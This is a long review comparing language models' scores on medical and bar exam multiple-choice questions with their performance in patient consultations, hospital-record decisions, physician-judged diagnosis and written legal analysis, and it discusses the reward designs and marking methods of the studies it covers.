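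An exam-style test can hide the problem because naming a disease and choosing how fast to act are different tasks. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured both on the same cases. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario could involve. Given the whole text of a scenario, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of attempts on average, but chose the right course of action in only 56.3%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

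The 39-point gap may exaggerate the danger, since telling someone to see a doctor today instead of calling an ambulance counts as fully wrong, and so does the reverse. The advice was also inconsistent. Two people in the study sent GPT-4o or one of the other models very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

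Newer systems still make inaccurate or harmful statements in emergencies. *Does the Citation Matter?* found at least one in 13.0% of the 146 AI Overviews it could check on this theme. It could not check the other 285 because their rubrics had no criterion that would penalise such an error.

### Explaining so that a patient acts on it

Bean and colleagues also used the ten scenarios in a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. They asked each participant to imagine having the symptoms, decide what to do and list the conditions behind the decision. Three groups each used one of the models. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

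| Model | Names a relevant condition, working alone | Mentions one in conversation with a participant | Right course of action, working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

In every group that used a model, fewer than 34.5% of participants' own answers included a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group did about as well on the course of action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using models named a relevant condition, that implies about 47% of the control group did.

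One of the two drops in accuracy, about 26 points, came when the model went from working alone to conversing with people, mostly because it never received the facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 people added more symptoms later. An exam question can't produce this failure because its author has already selected the relevant facts.

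A bigger loss, at least 34 points, came between the model's mention of a relevant condition and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants wrote down an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. A rubric might reward a clear list of possibilities for completeness, but such a list left participants with the hardest part, choosing among them.

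Bean and colleagues then checked whether exam scores would have predicted these results, using 236 MedQA questions on the same conditions as the scenarios. The models mostly passed the 60% mark that a human examinee needs, but their scores had almost no relation to how well people did with their help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

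These models date from 2024, and newer ones might hold a better conversation. The participants were also reading about symptoms, and someone in real pain may describe it more fully or take advice more seriously. Neither point makes the exam score a good predictor, because the same models took the exam and talked with the participants.

### Teaching consultation by reinforcement learning

If exam questions leave these skills out, a developer can try to train them directly, with a second language model acting as the patient. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built DoctorAgent-RL this way from Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the same base model as AlphaMed. The model first imitated 1,000 consultations. It then practised on simulated patients, with a limit of between 2 and 10 turns that changed from case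 to case. The reward for a consultation was

5 × (match of the diagnosis + match of the advice) + points for questions − penalties

Each match is scored from 0 to 1 by how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer. The model gains 1 point for a question the simulated patient can answer and loses 2 for one the patient refuses. It also loses 2 points for not keeping to one question at a time and 5 for failing to reach a diagnosis.

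Nine answerable questions earn 9 points, whether or not the answers change anything, which is almost as much as the 10 points for a perfect diagnosis with perfect advice. Training nevertheless seems to have improved the questions and not just their number. On the researchers' own test of 2,082 simulated cases, the version that had only imitated consultations asked the most questions but scored 6.5% lower than the fully trained model. The version without the imitation stage asked the fewest and scored 5.5% lower.

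DoctorAgent-RL's gain on HealthBench is harder to establish. Feng and colleagues report a score of 22.3% with GPT-4.1 as the judge and describe it as a substantial improvement on the base model under identical conditions, but their text does not give the base model's score. Ren and colleagues, also using GPT-4.1, had scored the base model higher, at 24.7, on a sample of 500 conversations. Lai and colleagues scored DoctorAgent-RL itself at 15.8. Differences in sample and set-up could explain all these discrepancies, so it is unknown how large the gain is or whether another team's test would confirm it.

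DoctorAgent-RL was also tested in online consultations with 20 real patients and gave exactly the right diagnosis for 70% of them. With so few patients, the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%, and no other model or doctor was tested on the same patients.

The evidence from Lai and colleagues is clearer, because they tested their model and its base side by side. They trained Doctor-R1 from Qwen3 8B on simulated consultations with two kinds of reward. One scored each turn on eight qualities, including safety, empathy and how useful the question was, and was set to −1 for unsafe advice regardless of the other scores. The other, given at the end, depended only on the diagnosis, with 1 for a correct one, ½ for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. They also trained a copy without the turn-by-turn reward.

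| Test | Base model | Reward for the diagnosis only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench: asking for missing context | 16.4 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| HealthBench: emergency referrals | 45.4 | 51.2 | 54.4 |
| HealthBench: matching language to the reader | 28.0 | 39.1 | 47.2 |
| HealthBench: whole test | 25.1 | 32.6 | 36.3 |
| MAQuE: correct diagnosis | 49% | 52% | 60% |
| MAQuE: empathy | 43.2 | 63.2 | 93.8 |

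Rewarding only the diagnosis produced 8.8 of the 10 points gained on asking for context. The simulated patient held back facts, so the model had to ask for them to reach the right diagnosis. This suggests that exam training fails to teach questioning mainly because exam questions supply all the facts, and less because the reward is simply right or wrong. Rewarding only the diagnosis produced a smaller share of the gains in communication, with 58% of the gain in matching language to the reader and 40% of the gain in empathy. At least with a simulated patient, a correct diagnosis doesn't depend on the patient feeling understood.

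Each column appears to come from a single training run. The turn-by-turn reward measures much the same qualities as HealthBench's axes, so some of the extra gain comes from training on what the benchmark tests. Both trained versions also looked up successful past consultations before each reply, which the base model did not do.

Consultation practice also seems to have helped with exams. Doctor-R1 scored 83.5% on MedQA, against 63.5% for its base model. Every score in that comparison is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. A 20-point gain is too large to be chance with that many questions, but the marking looks unreliable. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.5% on a general knowledge test in the same comparison, which is worse than random guessing, so the marking program probably failed to read many answers. Part of Doctor-R1's gain may again come from putting its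 answers where the program can read them.

### When the dialogue shrinks

Training on long interactions can also damage these skills. *Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* (2026) describes a training environment with more than 3,600 tasks and 135 tools, such as searching medical literature or calculating a severity score. Most tasks involve working through a case with tools, and only some involve questioning a patient. After training in this environment, Qwen3.5 9B drifted towards long monologues and used its tools less.

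They attribute this to the sparse reward, since a single score for the whole interaction doesn't show which questions were useful. Writing more in a single turn raises the chance of including the right answer and is easier to learn than taking turns. Longer replies then leave less room for further turns, which pushes the model further toward long single turns.

The reported declines are milder than the word "collapse" suggests. The worst version with reported figures was one of those that also learned from a "teacher" copy of the model, and its training kept overwriting the teacher. Its average interaction fell from 7.65 turns to 5.52, and its accuracy fell from 56.9% to 49.3%. In another version, replies grew until 91.7% of them hit the length limit. Ordinary RL reached the highest accuracy during training, 62.0%, but its reply length swung between about 7,700 and 10,800 tokens.

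The researchers' remedy combined a slowly changing teacher, which was told whether each attempt had succeeded, with a reward that shrank as replies grew longer. Interactions then stayed at 7.0 to 7.4 turns, and accuracy reached 61.1%. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* approaches the same problem through the reward. It compares feedback during the consultation with feedback on the outcome alone, in small simulated clinics where a program can compute the best sequence of questions.

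After training, the model could also no longer answer exam questions in a single reply. It scored zero on every benchmark in that format because it had learned to answer only by calling a tool that submits the answer. With the tools available, it scored 87.1% on MedQA, so it still had the knowledge. This is the reverse of the AlphaMed problem, since practice in one way of answering had left the model unable to use the other.

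All of these projects depend on simulated patients, which may be the weakest part of the method. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models in place of the participants. The simulated users did better than the real ones, and their results only weakly matched those of people given the same scenarios and models. Simulated patients answer questions in full sentences, and they don't forget symptoms or decide that the advice is overcautious. *ResidencyRL* (2026) extends simulated consultations to as many as 68 turns, while most earlier systems stopped at 10 or 12, and uses Gemini 3.5 to run the simulation across about 57,000 cases. Longer practice with cooperative simulated patients may still not prepare a model for real ones.

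### Whether a better prompt would be enough

A developer could reply that models already have these skills but aren't told to use them. Chatbots answer the message they receive because most users want an answer. Li and colleagues found that models given no option to ask questions never asked any, which reflects their instructions as much as their ability. The models that Bean and colleagues tested could clearly identify the relevant conditions, since they did so in 95% of cases when given all the facts.

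The *MediQ* results support this only in part, because the models had some of the skill but needed more than a sentence in the prompt to use it. Most did worse when they were simply allowed to ask questions. They improved when they followed a procedure of rating their confidence on a five-point scale, explaining the rating, repeating this three times, and asking a question only if the average was too low. Li and colleagues calculate that their best system recovered 51.2% of the accuracy lost to missing information. The scores in their table imply a range from 9% for Llama 3 70B on MedQA to 53% for the same model on the skin cases.

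The more recent *Healthcare AI GYM for Medical Agents* gave the untrained model the same tools and multi-turn procedure as the trained one. Training added a modest 3.9 points on average across 18 benchmarks, which suggests that a good procedure already provides much of what RL appears to teach in such systems. However, most of those benchmarks have one right answer and do not involve a patient.

The reply is untested for advice to the public. Bean and colleagues did not vary the prompt. Patients can't be expected to write a prompt, but the company that runs the chatbot can. An instruction to ask about fever might well recover some of the 26 points lost because participants never gave the models the facts. It is less clear what instruction would recover the larger loss, which occurred when the model mentioned the right condition but the participant left it out of their answer.

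None of these studies compared an exam-trained model with its own base model on questioning patients. Feng and colleagues found that HuatuoGPT-o1 7B asked very few questions and sometimes slipped into describing symptoms as if it were the patient, but Qwen2.5 7B, without that training, also tended to diagnose straight away. *ALFA* (2025), which trains models to ask better clinical questions, has a design that would allow this comparison. It runs the *MediQ* consultations with one fixed model deciding when to stop and what to answer, and changes only the model that writes the questions. Having AlphaMed and Qwen2.5 7B each write the questions, with the same prompt, would show whether exam training had made them better or worse.

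## Decisions on patient records and consultations judged by physicians

Ren and colleagues compared 13 medical models of up to 8 billion parameters with their base models. Each model and its base answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly from exams, and then took MR-Bench, a test of decisions about hospital patients that the researchers built from the records of 1,000 admissions.

### Choosing drugs and procedures from hospital records

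The records come from a large database of intensive care patients, with identifying details removed. Ren and colleagues drew 250 admissions from each of four time periods, because guidelines and drug approvals change. The model receives each patient's diagnoses, history of the current illness, past illnesses, allergies and medicines taken before admission. Ren and colleagues left out discharge summaries, which can reveal the final diagnosis and treatment.

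The model then faces two kinds of question, each with eight options.

- **Medication.** Part of the patient's prescription list is hidden, and the model must identify what is missing. Many of the wrong options are drugs known to interact badly with the right one.
- **Procedures.** The model must pick out the procedures the patient had during the stay. The wrong options come from other patients' records.

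If the pregnant woman had been admitted to hospital with a kidney infection, the model would see her diagnosis, allergies and usual medicines, and would have to pick the hidden antibiotic from eight drugs.

Ren and colleagues kept the answer options because they had seen how much a HealthBench score can change with the judge model. MR-Bench changes the question content but keeps a format close to an exam's. It can show whether exam gains extend to messy hospital records, but it can't measure a format gap.

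The answer key also records what the patient's doctors did, which may not have been the only sound choice. Ren and colleagues give no scores for physicians, so we don't know how often another doctor would have made the same choice.

### Exam gains beside MR-Bench gains

Ren and colleagues report relative changes (the change in score divided by the base model's score), which the table shows next to the scores. The AlphaMed version here is built on Llama 3.1 8B. Thapa and colleagues trained BioMed-R1 on hard reasoning questions.

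| Medical model | Base model | Eight question sets | Relative change | MR-Bench | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | Gemma 3 4B | 44.0% → 51.6% | +17% | 37.1% → 26.9% | −27% |
| m1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6% → 59.8% | +10% | 40.4% → 39.1% | −3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | 54.6% → 58.4% | +7% | 40.4% → 41.0% | +1.5% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 57.8% | +12% | 28.5% → 37.3% | +31% |
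| AlphaMed 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 59.0% | +15% | 28.5% → 37.1% | +30% |
| BioMed-R1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 51.5% → 61.3% | +19% | 28.5% → 39.7% | +40% |

MedGemma 4B had one of the largest relative gains on the question sets and the largest loss on MR-Bench. Nearly all of the loss came from the procedure questions, where its score fell from 50.4% to 32.4%, a drop far too large to be chance. The drop is specific to this task, since MedGemma beat the same base model in all three answer formats that Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested. MedGemma's training was broad, so exam questions may not have caused the loss.

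The scores of m1 and the smaller HuatuoGPT-o1 changed by 1.3 and 0.6 points, which is too little to interpret, since two equally good models could differ by about 3 points by chance on 1,000 cases. So m1's exam gain probably did little for its decisions on patient records, but there is no good evidence that its training did harm.

One other model, ClinicalGPT-R1, scored a fifth lower than its base model on both tests. Its published weights seem to be faulty. When Ren and colleagues asked it how to stop a cough, it repeated its answer several times and then moved on to questions about cell biology and set theory.

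### Why gains on a weak base model mislead

The Qwen version of HuatuoGPT-o1 gained 1.5% on MR-Bench and the Llama version gained 31%, though both had the same kind of training. These percentages are relative to each base model's score, which exaggerates the contrast. The Llama version gained about 9 points, which is 31% of Llama's base score of 28.5 but would have been only 22% of Qwen's 40.4. Even after medical training, the Llama version scored 3 points below the Qwen model that had none.

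The same effect was stronger on the medication questions. The medical model MedS³ scored 28.7%, compared with 15.3% for its Llama base. This 88% relative gain was the largest in the study, but the model still got about seven in ten of these questions wrong.

Even in points, the Llama-based models gained far more than the Qwen-based ones, but improved medical knowledge is probably not the main reason. Untrained Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 are only 3 points apart on the eight question sets, but 12 points apart on MR-Bench. It seems that Llama had nearly as much medical knowledge as Qwen and lost marks for some other reason.

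The other Llama-based models support this. Nine of the 13 medical models start from Llama 3 or Llama 3.1, and all nine improved on MR-Bench, by 7 to 15 points. Their gains on MR-Bench were only weakly related to their gains on the question sets, with a rank correlation of about 0.1. If exam skill were carrying over, the models that gained most on the question sets should also have gained most on MR-Bench. AdaThink-Med gained 2 points on the question sets and 12 on MR-Bench, while AlphaMed gained 8 and 9.

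A likely explanation is that almost any further training fixed something simple, such as how the Llama models handled questions with more than one right option. Qwen2.5 may not have had that problem, so its medical versions would have had little to gain. Such gains would resemble the layout gains that Taveekitworachai and colleagues found, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm the explanation.

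In Ren and colleagues' results, medical training raised MR-Bench scores when the base model was weak on the test and added little or nothing when it was stronger. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that exam gains do not carry over to MR-Bench. The choice of base model mattered more than the medical training. Qwen3 8B, a general model, scored 43.6%, slightly above the best medical model, and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 64.1%.

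### From guideline questions to laboratory reports

In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe Med Evidence Bench, a newer test with 1,536 items in Chinese at three levels, and evaluate ten AI systems on it. The test drops the answer options as it moves closer to clinical work.

| Level | Items | What the system receives | Range of scores |
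|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | 319 | A multiple-choice question about a guideline's recommendation | 97.5–99.7% |
| Standardised scenarios | 852 | A short case with a stated question and all the facts needed to answer it | 29.2–65.8% |
| Real laboratory reports | 365 | A patient's complete report, with little background and no stated problem | 18.2–44.7% |

Physicians wrote criteria for every item and tied each medical claim to a passage in a guideline, consensus statement or textbook, so a reader can check why a reply lost a point. On a sample of laboratory items, the judge model's verdicts agreed with the majority of three physicians about as well as an individual physician's did.

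The score treats dangerous mistakes more harshly than HealthBench does:

score = points earned in replies with no safety-critical error ÷ all the positive points available

Reply 1 to the pregnant woman's message presented ciprofloxacin as a good choice and scored 13% under HealthBench's formula. Here it would score zero if the physicians had listed that error as safety-critical.

All ten systems scored almost perfectly on the guidelines, but none earned half of the points on the laboratory reports. This drop cannot be attributed to removing the answer options alone, because the levels also differ in medical content, marking criteria and the amount of information supplied. A laboratory prompt is about seven times as long as a scenario prompt.

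Zhao and colleagues split the marks for laboratory reports into stages, which shows where the systems went wrong.

| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Noticing the relevant findings | 77.0% |
| Calculating a clinical index or score | 39.2% |
| Matching the findings to published evidence | 16.5% |
| Applying that evidence to the patient | 36.6% |
| Recommending what to do next | 16.0% |

The 16.5% for matching evidence is less bad than it looks, because a reply had to name a source, usually a Chinese guideline, to earn those points, and the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. Every system did better at applying the evidence than at matching it, so some replies must have used the right rule without citing it. This mismatch between the prompt and the scoring does not explain the low score for recommendations. However, Zhao and colleagues did not test physicians, so it is unclear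 how many of these points a specialist writing a normal report would earn.

### Two medical systems in the lead

Two of the ten systems specialise in medicine. Baichuan-M4 is the successor to the rubric-trained M2 and M3, and OpenEvidence is an online service that answers clinicians' questions. The table compares them with four of the general models and gives ranks among all ten in brackets.

| System | Standardised scenarios | Laboratory reports |
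|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M4 (medical) | 65.8% (1) | 37.4% (2) |
| OpenEvidence (medical) | 36.3% (7) | 44.7% (1) |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% (4) | 34.5% (3) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.4% (6) | 31.3% (5) |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 45.3% (2) | 25.2% (7) |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 44.8% (3) | 21.3% (9) |

Across the ten systems, performance on one open-ended level correlated only weakly with performance on the other (rank correlation 0.19), although with so few systems the true figure could be anywhere from −0.51 to 0.73. Reply length does not explain the systems' ranking on the laboratory reports, which stayed the same after Zhao and colleagues corrected for it.

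Medical systems led both open-ended levels, and Baichuan-M4 beat the best general model by 20 points on the standardised scenarios. This is evidence against reading MedGemma's loss on MR-Bench as a sign that specialising in medicine generally makes models worse at open-ended work. But the results don't show that medical training caused the lead, because Zhao and colleagues did not test the models these systems started from.

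The two systems also differ from the general models in other ways. Zhao and colleagues used OpenEvidence through its website and most of the others through programming interfaces. Many of the criteria cite Chinese guidelines, which Baichuan, a Chinese medical company, probably used in training. Baichuan-M4's lead is uneven. On laboratory reports, it was the best at matching findings to evidence (34.4%) but the worst at noticing the relevant findings (58.3%) and recommending next steps (8.2%).

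The NYU Langone physicians, by contrast, rated the general chatbots higher than the specialised systems. Whether specialised systems do better seems to depend on the questions and the marking.

### AMIE's blinded consultations

Physicians can also judge a whole consultation. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) compares AMIE, a Google system for medical conversations, with primary care physicians. Actors played patients and consulted either AMIE or a physician by text chat. The study was randomised and double-blind, so raters did not know whether AMIE or a physician had conducted a consultation.

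The actors rated each conversation when it ended. AMIE and the physicians answered a questionnaire after each case, and specialists in the relevant field rated both the conversation and the answers.

AMIE did significantly better than the physicians on 24 of the 26 measures rated by actors and 28 of the 32 rated by specialists. Chance alone would produce only one or two significant differences in 26. But the 24 should not be counted as separate advantages, because the measures overlap. An actor who finds a conversation pleasant will probably rate it higher for politeness, empathy and listening.

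The conditions favoured AMIE. Primary care physicians normally talk to their patients in person and can look at their charts, but here they had to type into an unfamiliar chat window without charts. Actors also know which symptoms they are supposed to have and answer when asked, unlike many of the people in the experiment by Bean and colleagues. The study is good evidence that AMIE does better in text consultations than doctors who rarely work that way, but weaker evidence about ordinary appointments.

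Google has since tried AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that most patients rated the conversations favourably on nearly every measure, and clinicians rated them higher still. More patients gave neutral answers about AMIE's honesty and whether it would keep their information confidential than on other measures. More than a fifth felt unable to rate things such as whether it had given an appropriate treatment plan. The ratings cover only AMIE, so they don't show whether patients would have preferred a doctor.

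### Microsoft's step-by-step diagnosis

In Microsoft's study, physicians competed with AI systems instead of rating them. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025, early version) turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI system starts with little information, chooses which questions to ask and which tests to order, and decides when to name a diagnosis. There are no answer options, but each case has an expected diagnosis, so the exercise is closer to a long free-response question than to a HealthBench conversation.

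Microsoft's MAI-DxO is a procedure that runs on top of existing language models. According to Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026), it simulates a panel of clinical experts. The final paper appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026, together with the company's announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The paper adds a set of more typical emergency department cases. EconoTimes reports the main results in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

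| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with textbooks and online references | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On the emergency cases, MAI-DxO diagnosed 80% correctly and the physicians 47%.

The emergency result is more relevant to everyday medicine than the journal result. The journal selects unusual cases from many specialties, so a generalist working alone is bound to struggle. A hospital would normally have a team of specialists handle such patients, but Microsoft did not test such teams. Some of the published journal cases may also have been in the underlying models' pretraining data. On the typical cases, the physicians scored 11 points higher than on the complex ones and MAI-DxO scored 3 points lower, but MAI-DxO still led by 33 points.

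A version of MAI-DxO designed to save money scored 81% on the complex cases, and its estimated test costs were less than half those of the systems it was compared with. The study did not measure treatment or patient outcomes. Microsoft plans a trial with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare MAI-DxO's assessments with physicians'.

Researchers from that hospital and Harvard Medical School have already tested an OpenAI reasoning model on real emergency cases. In one, the model correctly suspected from a patient's records that lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart, explained the symptoms. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), the model matched and often outperformed doctors across a series of experiments. The records were written for patient care, not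 for an exam, but they contained information that doctors and nurses had already collected.

### Where these abilities came from

None of these results shows what exam-question RL does, because none of the systems was built by that method alone. AMIE learned partly by imitating consultations it had generated by practising with itself, and it answers patients by following a fixed routine of analysing the information, drafting a reply and improving the draft. MAI-DxO uses a procedure that raised the accuracy of existing models by an average of 11 points without further training, which fits the finding by Li and colleagues that models ask better questions when they follow a set procedure. The systems show what AI can do in a consultation, and a developer could achieve some of it without changing a model's weights.

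*AgentClinic*, a test of older models, comes closer to isolating the effect of medical training. Each model had up to 20 exchanges to question a simulated patient, played by GPT-4, and request measurements before diagnosing a case adapted from MedQA. Two of the medical models can be compared with general models from the families they were built on.

| Medical model | General model | Correct diagnoses |
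|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B | 19.0% → 58.3% |
| Meditron 70B | Llama 2 70B | 4.5% → 29.1% |

Both medical models did much better than Llama 2, but the weak-base problem applies here too. Llama 2's score of 4.5% suggests it could barely take part in the exercise, so much of the gain may come from learning to hold the conversation and commit to a diagnosis. Both medical models also learned from a wide range of medical material, not only exam questions. Three physicians averaged 54% on the same test, but the margin of error of 28.5 points is too wide to show whether any of the models had reached a doctor's level.

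## Bar exam scores and the quality of written legal analysis

Bar exams, the licensing exams for lawyers, give the same candidates both multiple-choice questions and written work, so they are well suited to comparing choosing an answer with writing one. GPT-4 passed an exam of this kind in 2023, and the result was widely publicised.

### What each part of a bar exam asks for

Many US states share the Uniform Bar Exam. Multiple-choice questions make up half the score, essays 30% and practical drafting 20%, according to *What Is the UBE?* in The Bar Examiner, the exam board's own magazine. Candidates answer 200 multiple-choice questions in six hours, write six essays in 30 minutes each and complete two drafting tasks in 90 minutes each.

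Here is an invented dispute in all three forms. A roofer agrees to replace a roof for $20,000. Halfway through, the roofer demands another $5,000. The owner agrees but later refuses to pay it.

| Part | What the candidate receives | What earns the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | The story above, the question "Must the owner pay the extra $5,000?" and four options | The right letter |
| Essay | A page of facts, which also mentions hidden rot under the old tiles and the roofer's threat to leave the house open to the rain, and the question "What are the parties' rights?" | Finding the issues, stating the rules and applying them to the facts |
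| Drafting task | The contract, the emails, several court decisions and a request for a letter to the roofer's lawyer | A usable letter built from those documents |

The usual rule is that the owner owes nothing extra, because the roofer promised nothing new in return. A candidate who recognises that rule among the options gets the mark. In the essay, the rot matters because many courts enforce a fair price change when neither side foresaw the problem, and the threat raises the question of duress. The candidate has to spot these issues without being prompted and, in a good answer, argues both sides before reaching a conclusion.

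*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiple-choice question as asking about one specific legal issue in a short invented story. The exam's author has therefore already done the issue-spotting. The Bar Examiner's *The Multistate Essay Examination (MEE)* lists issue-spotting first among the essay's purposes, followed by separating relevant facts from irrelevant ones and presenting a reasoned analysis. The drafting task needs little memorised law, because the file contains all the law the candidate may use. It tests whether the candidate can work from documents and write for a particular reader, either persuasively or in a neutral memo.

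Law students learn to write legal analysis in four steps: issue, rule, application and conclusion. Multiple-choice marking checks only the conclusion. Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, trained small models to explain their bar exam answers in those four steps, but marked only the letter the models chose. With 20 training questions from each of seven subjects, Llama 3 8B's average accuracy rose from 36% to 52.5%. The share of its answers that the marking program couldn't read also fell, from 30% to under 5%, so some of the gain came from better formatting, as it did in medical exam training.

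Olson (2019) points out in *13 Best Practices for Grading Essays and Performance Tests* that a candidate who narrows a multiple-choice question to two options and picks the wrong one gets no credit. An essay that states the correct rule and applies it sensibly should earn substantial credit even if its conclusion is wrong. The verifiable rewards used to train medical and legal models are like multiple-choice scoring in that they give no partial credit.

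A new version of the exam has run alongside the old one since July 2026, according to The Bar Examiner. Standalone multiple-choice questions make up 49% of the new score, sets of questions about one client's situation 21%, and drafting and research tasks 30%, according to the National Conference of Bar Examiners' *NextGen UBE Blueprint* (2025). Some of the sets and tasks also include multiple-choice questions, so multiple choice still accounts for more than half of the available marks.

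### How well one part predicts another in people

*Relationships Among Bar Examination Component Scores* (Case, 2008), a study by bar examiners, compared candidates' scores on different parts of the exam in nine jurisdictions. After a correction for the imprecision of short tests, multiple-choice scores had a correlation of 0.78 with essay scores and 0.58 with drafting scores. Squaring these correlations shows that multiple-choice scores share about 61% of their variation with essay scores and 34% with drafting scores.

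In people, multiple-choice skill predicts essay-writing fairly well and drafting less well. But candidates have spent years reading cases and writing about them before they take the exam, so their education has trained all these skills together. The correlation therefore gives little reason to expect that a model trained only to answer multiple-choice questions would also write better essays.

### GPT-4's pass in 2023

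In *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of GPT-4 all three parts of the exam. Their results first appeared in 2023.

| Part | GPT-4's raw score | GPT-4's exam points | ChatGPT's exam points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 75.7% | 157 of 200 | 116 |
| Essays | 4.2 of 6 | 84 of 120 | 60 |
| Drafting | 4.2 of 6 | 56 of 80 | 37 |
| Total | | 297 of 400 | 213 |

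The average human candidate gets 68% of the multiple-choice questions right. States set the pass mark between 260 and 273, so GPT-4's score of 297 would pass in every state.

The points for written work are less certain than those for multiple choice. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a practising lawyer, marked the essays by comparing them with good answers that state boards had published. Other lawyers marked blinded samples at least as highly. Bar graders normally work from a detailed analysis of each question, and Olson recommends that they first mark about 30 papers to settle on a common standard. The researchers also converted marks to exam points in simple proportion, so 4.2 out of 6 became 84 out of 120, both 70%. In a real exam, the board rescales written marks to match the spread of that state's multiple-choice scores, so a 4.2 could be worth more or less.

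### Why the percentile moved

Katz and colleagues remarked in a footnote that 297 points would put GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile of candidates, and that became the headline figure. In a re-evaluation that Fernandes and colleagues summarise, Martínez compared the same score with a different group of candidates.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
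| Candidates in a February sitting | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| Candidates in a July sitting | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Most February candidates failed the exam in July, so they are easier to outscore. The figures for first-time candidates and for those who passed are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve.

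GPT-4 ranked higher on multiple choice than on written work in every group of test takers, and the difference was widest among people who had passed. Compared with them, its 157 on the multiple-choice half of the exam was at the 69th percentile, and its 140 on the written half was at the 15th. Passing candidates' scores are close together, so a difference of 17 points out of 200 can separate the upper third from the bottom sixth.

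Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice part, and GPT-4 scored 75.6%, almost exactly its original score. The written marks are the weak point in both analyses. If the researchers marked generously, GPT-4's true rank on written work was even lower, but it would still have passed the exam unless their marks were far too high. The result is now mainly of historical interest because later models are much stronger, but GPT-4 ranked higher on multiple-choice questions than on essays, which is a reason to look for the same pattern elsewhere.

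### LEXam's two kinds of question

LEXam (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection with both open and multiple-choice questions. Its 7,537 questions, in English and German, come from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Of these, 2,841 are open questions, for which law professors wrote answers averaging about 250 words. The other 4,696 are multiple choice.

The two sets contain different questions, so the difference between their scores doesn't measure the effect of format alone. About 92% of the multiple-choice questions concern Swiss law, compared with 63% of the open-ended ones, and models do worse on Swiss law than on international law.

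A panel of three judge models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 32B) marks the open answers. Two researchers with doctoral-level legal training wrote the marking instructions and revised them in a pilot study until the marks satisfied them. The instructions require each judge to follow the structure of the professor's answer and to deduct points for wrong or invented citations. Each open question also comes with guidance on the expected reasoning, such as spotting an issue, recalling a rule or applying it.

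The final mark is the lowest of the three. Some of the judges are also models under test, and taking the lowest mark stops any one of them from raising the final mark for its own answers or a related model's.

To check the panel, Fan and colleagues had three legal experts independently mark 50 answers on a scale from 0 to 10. They then left out one expert at a time and tested whether the panel or that expert came closer to the average of the other two. The panel came closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers. On this one set of answers, it therefore agreed with the experts at least as well as they agreed with each other. The models and experts disagreed most on answers that the experts themselves disagreed about.

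### How models rank in the two formats

Seven models answered the open questions and a set of 385 multiple-choice questions. Fan and colleagues posed each multiple-choice question in four versions, with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options.

| Model | Open questions (score out of 100) | 4 options | 16 options | 32 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4 | 68.6% | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.9 | 60.9% | 40.4% | 33.0% |
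| GPT-4.1 | 57.5 | 58.0% | 33.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.9 | 53.7% | 22.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9 | 57.5% | 36.9% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.5 | 58.6% | 28.9% | 16.0% |
| o3-mini | 48.1 | 50.0% | 24.5% | 17.0% |

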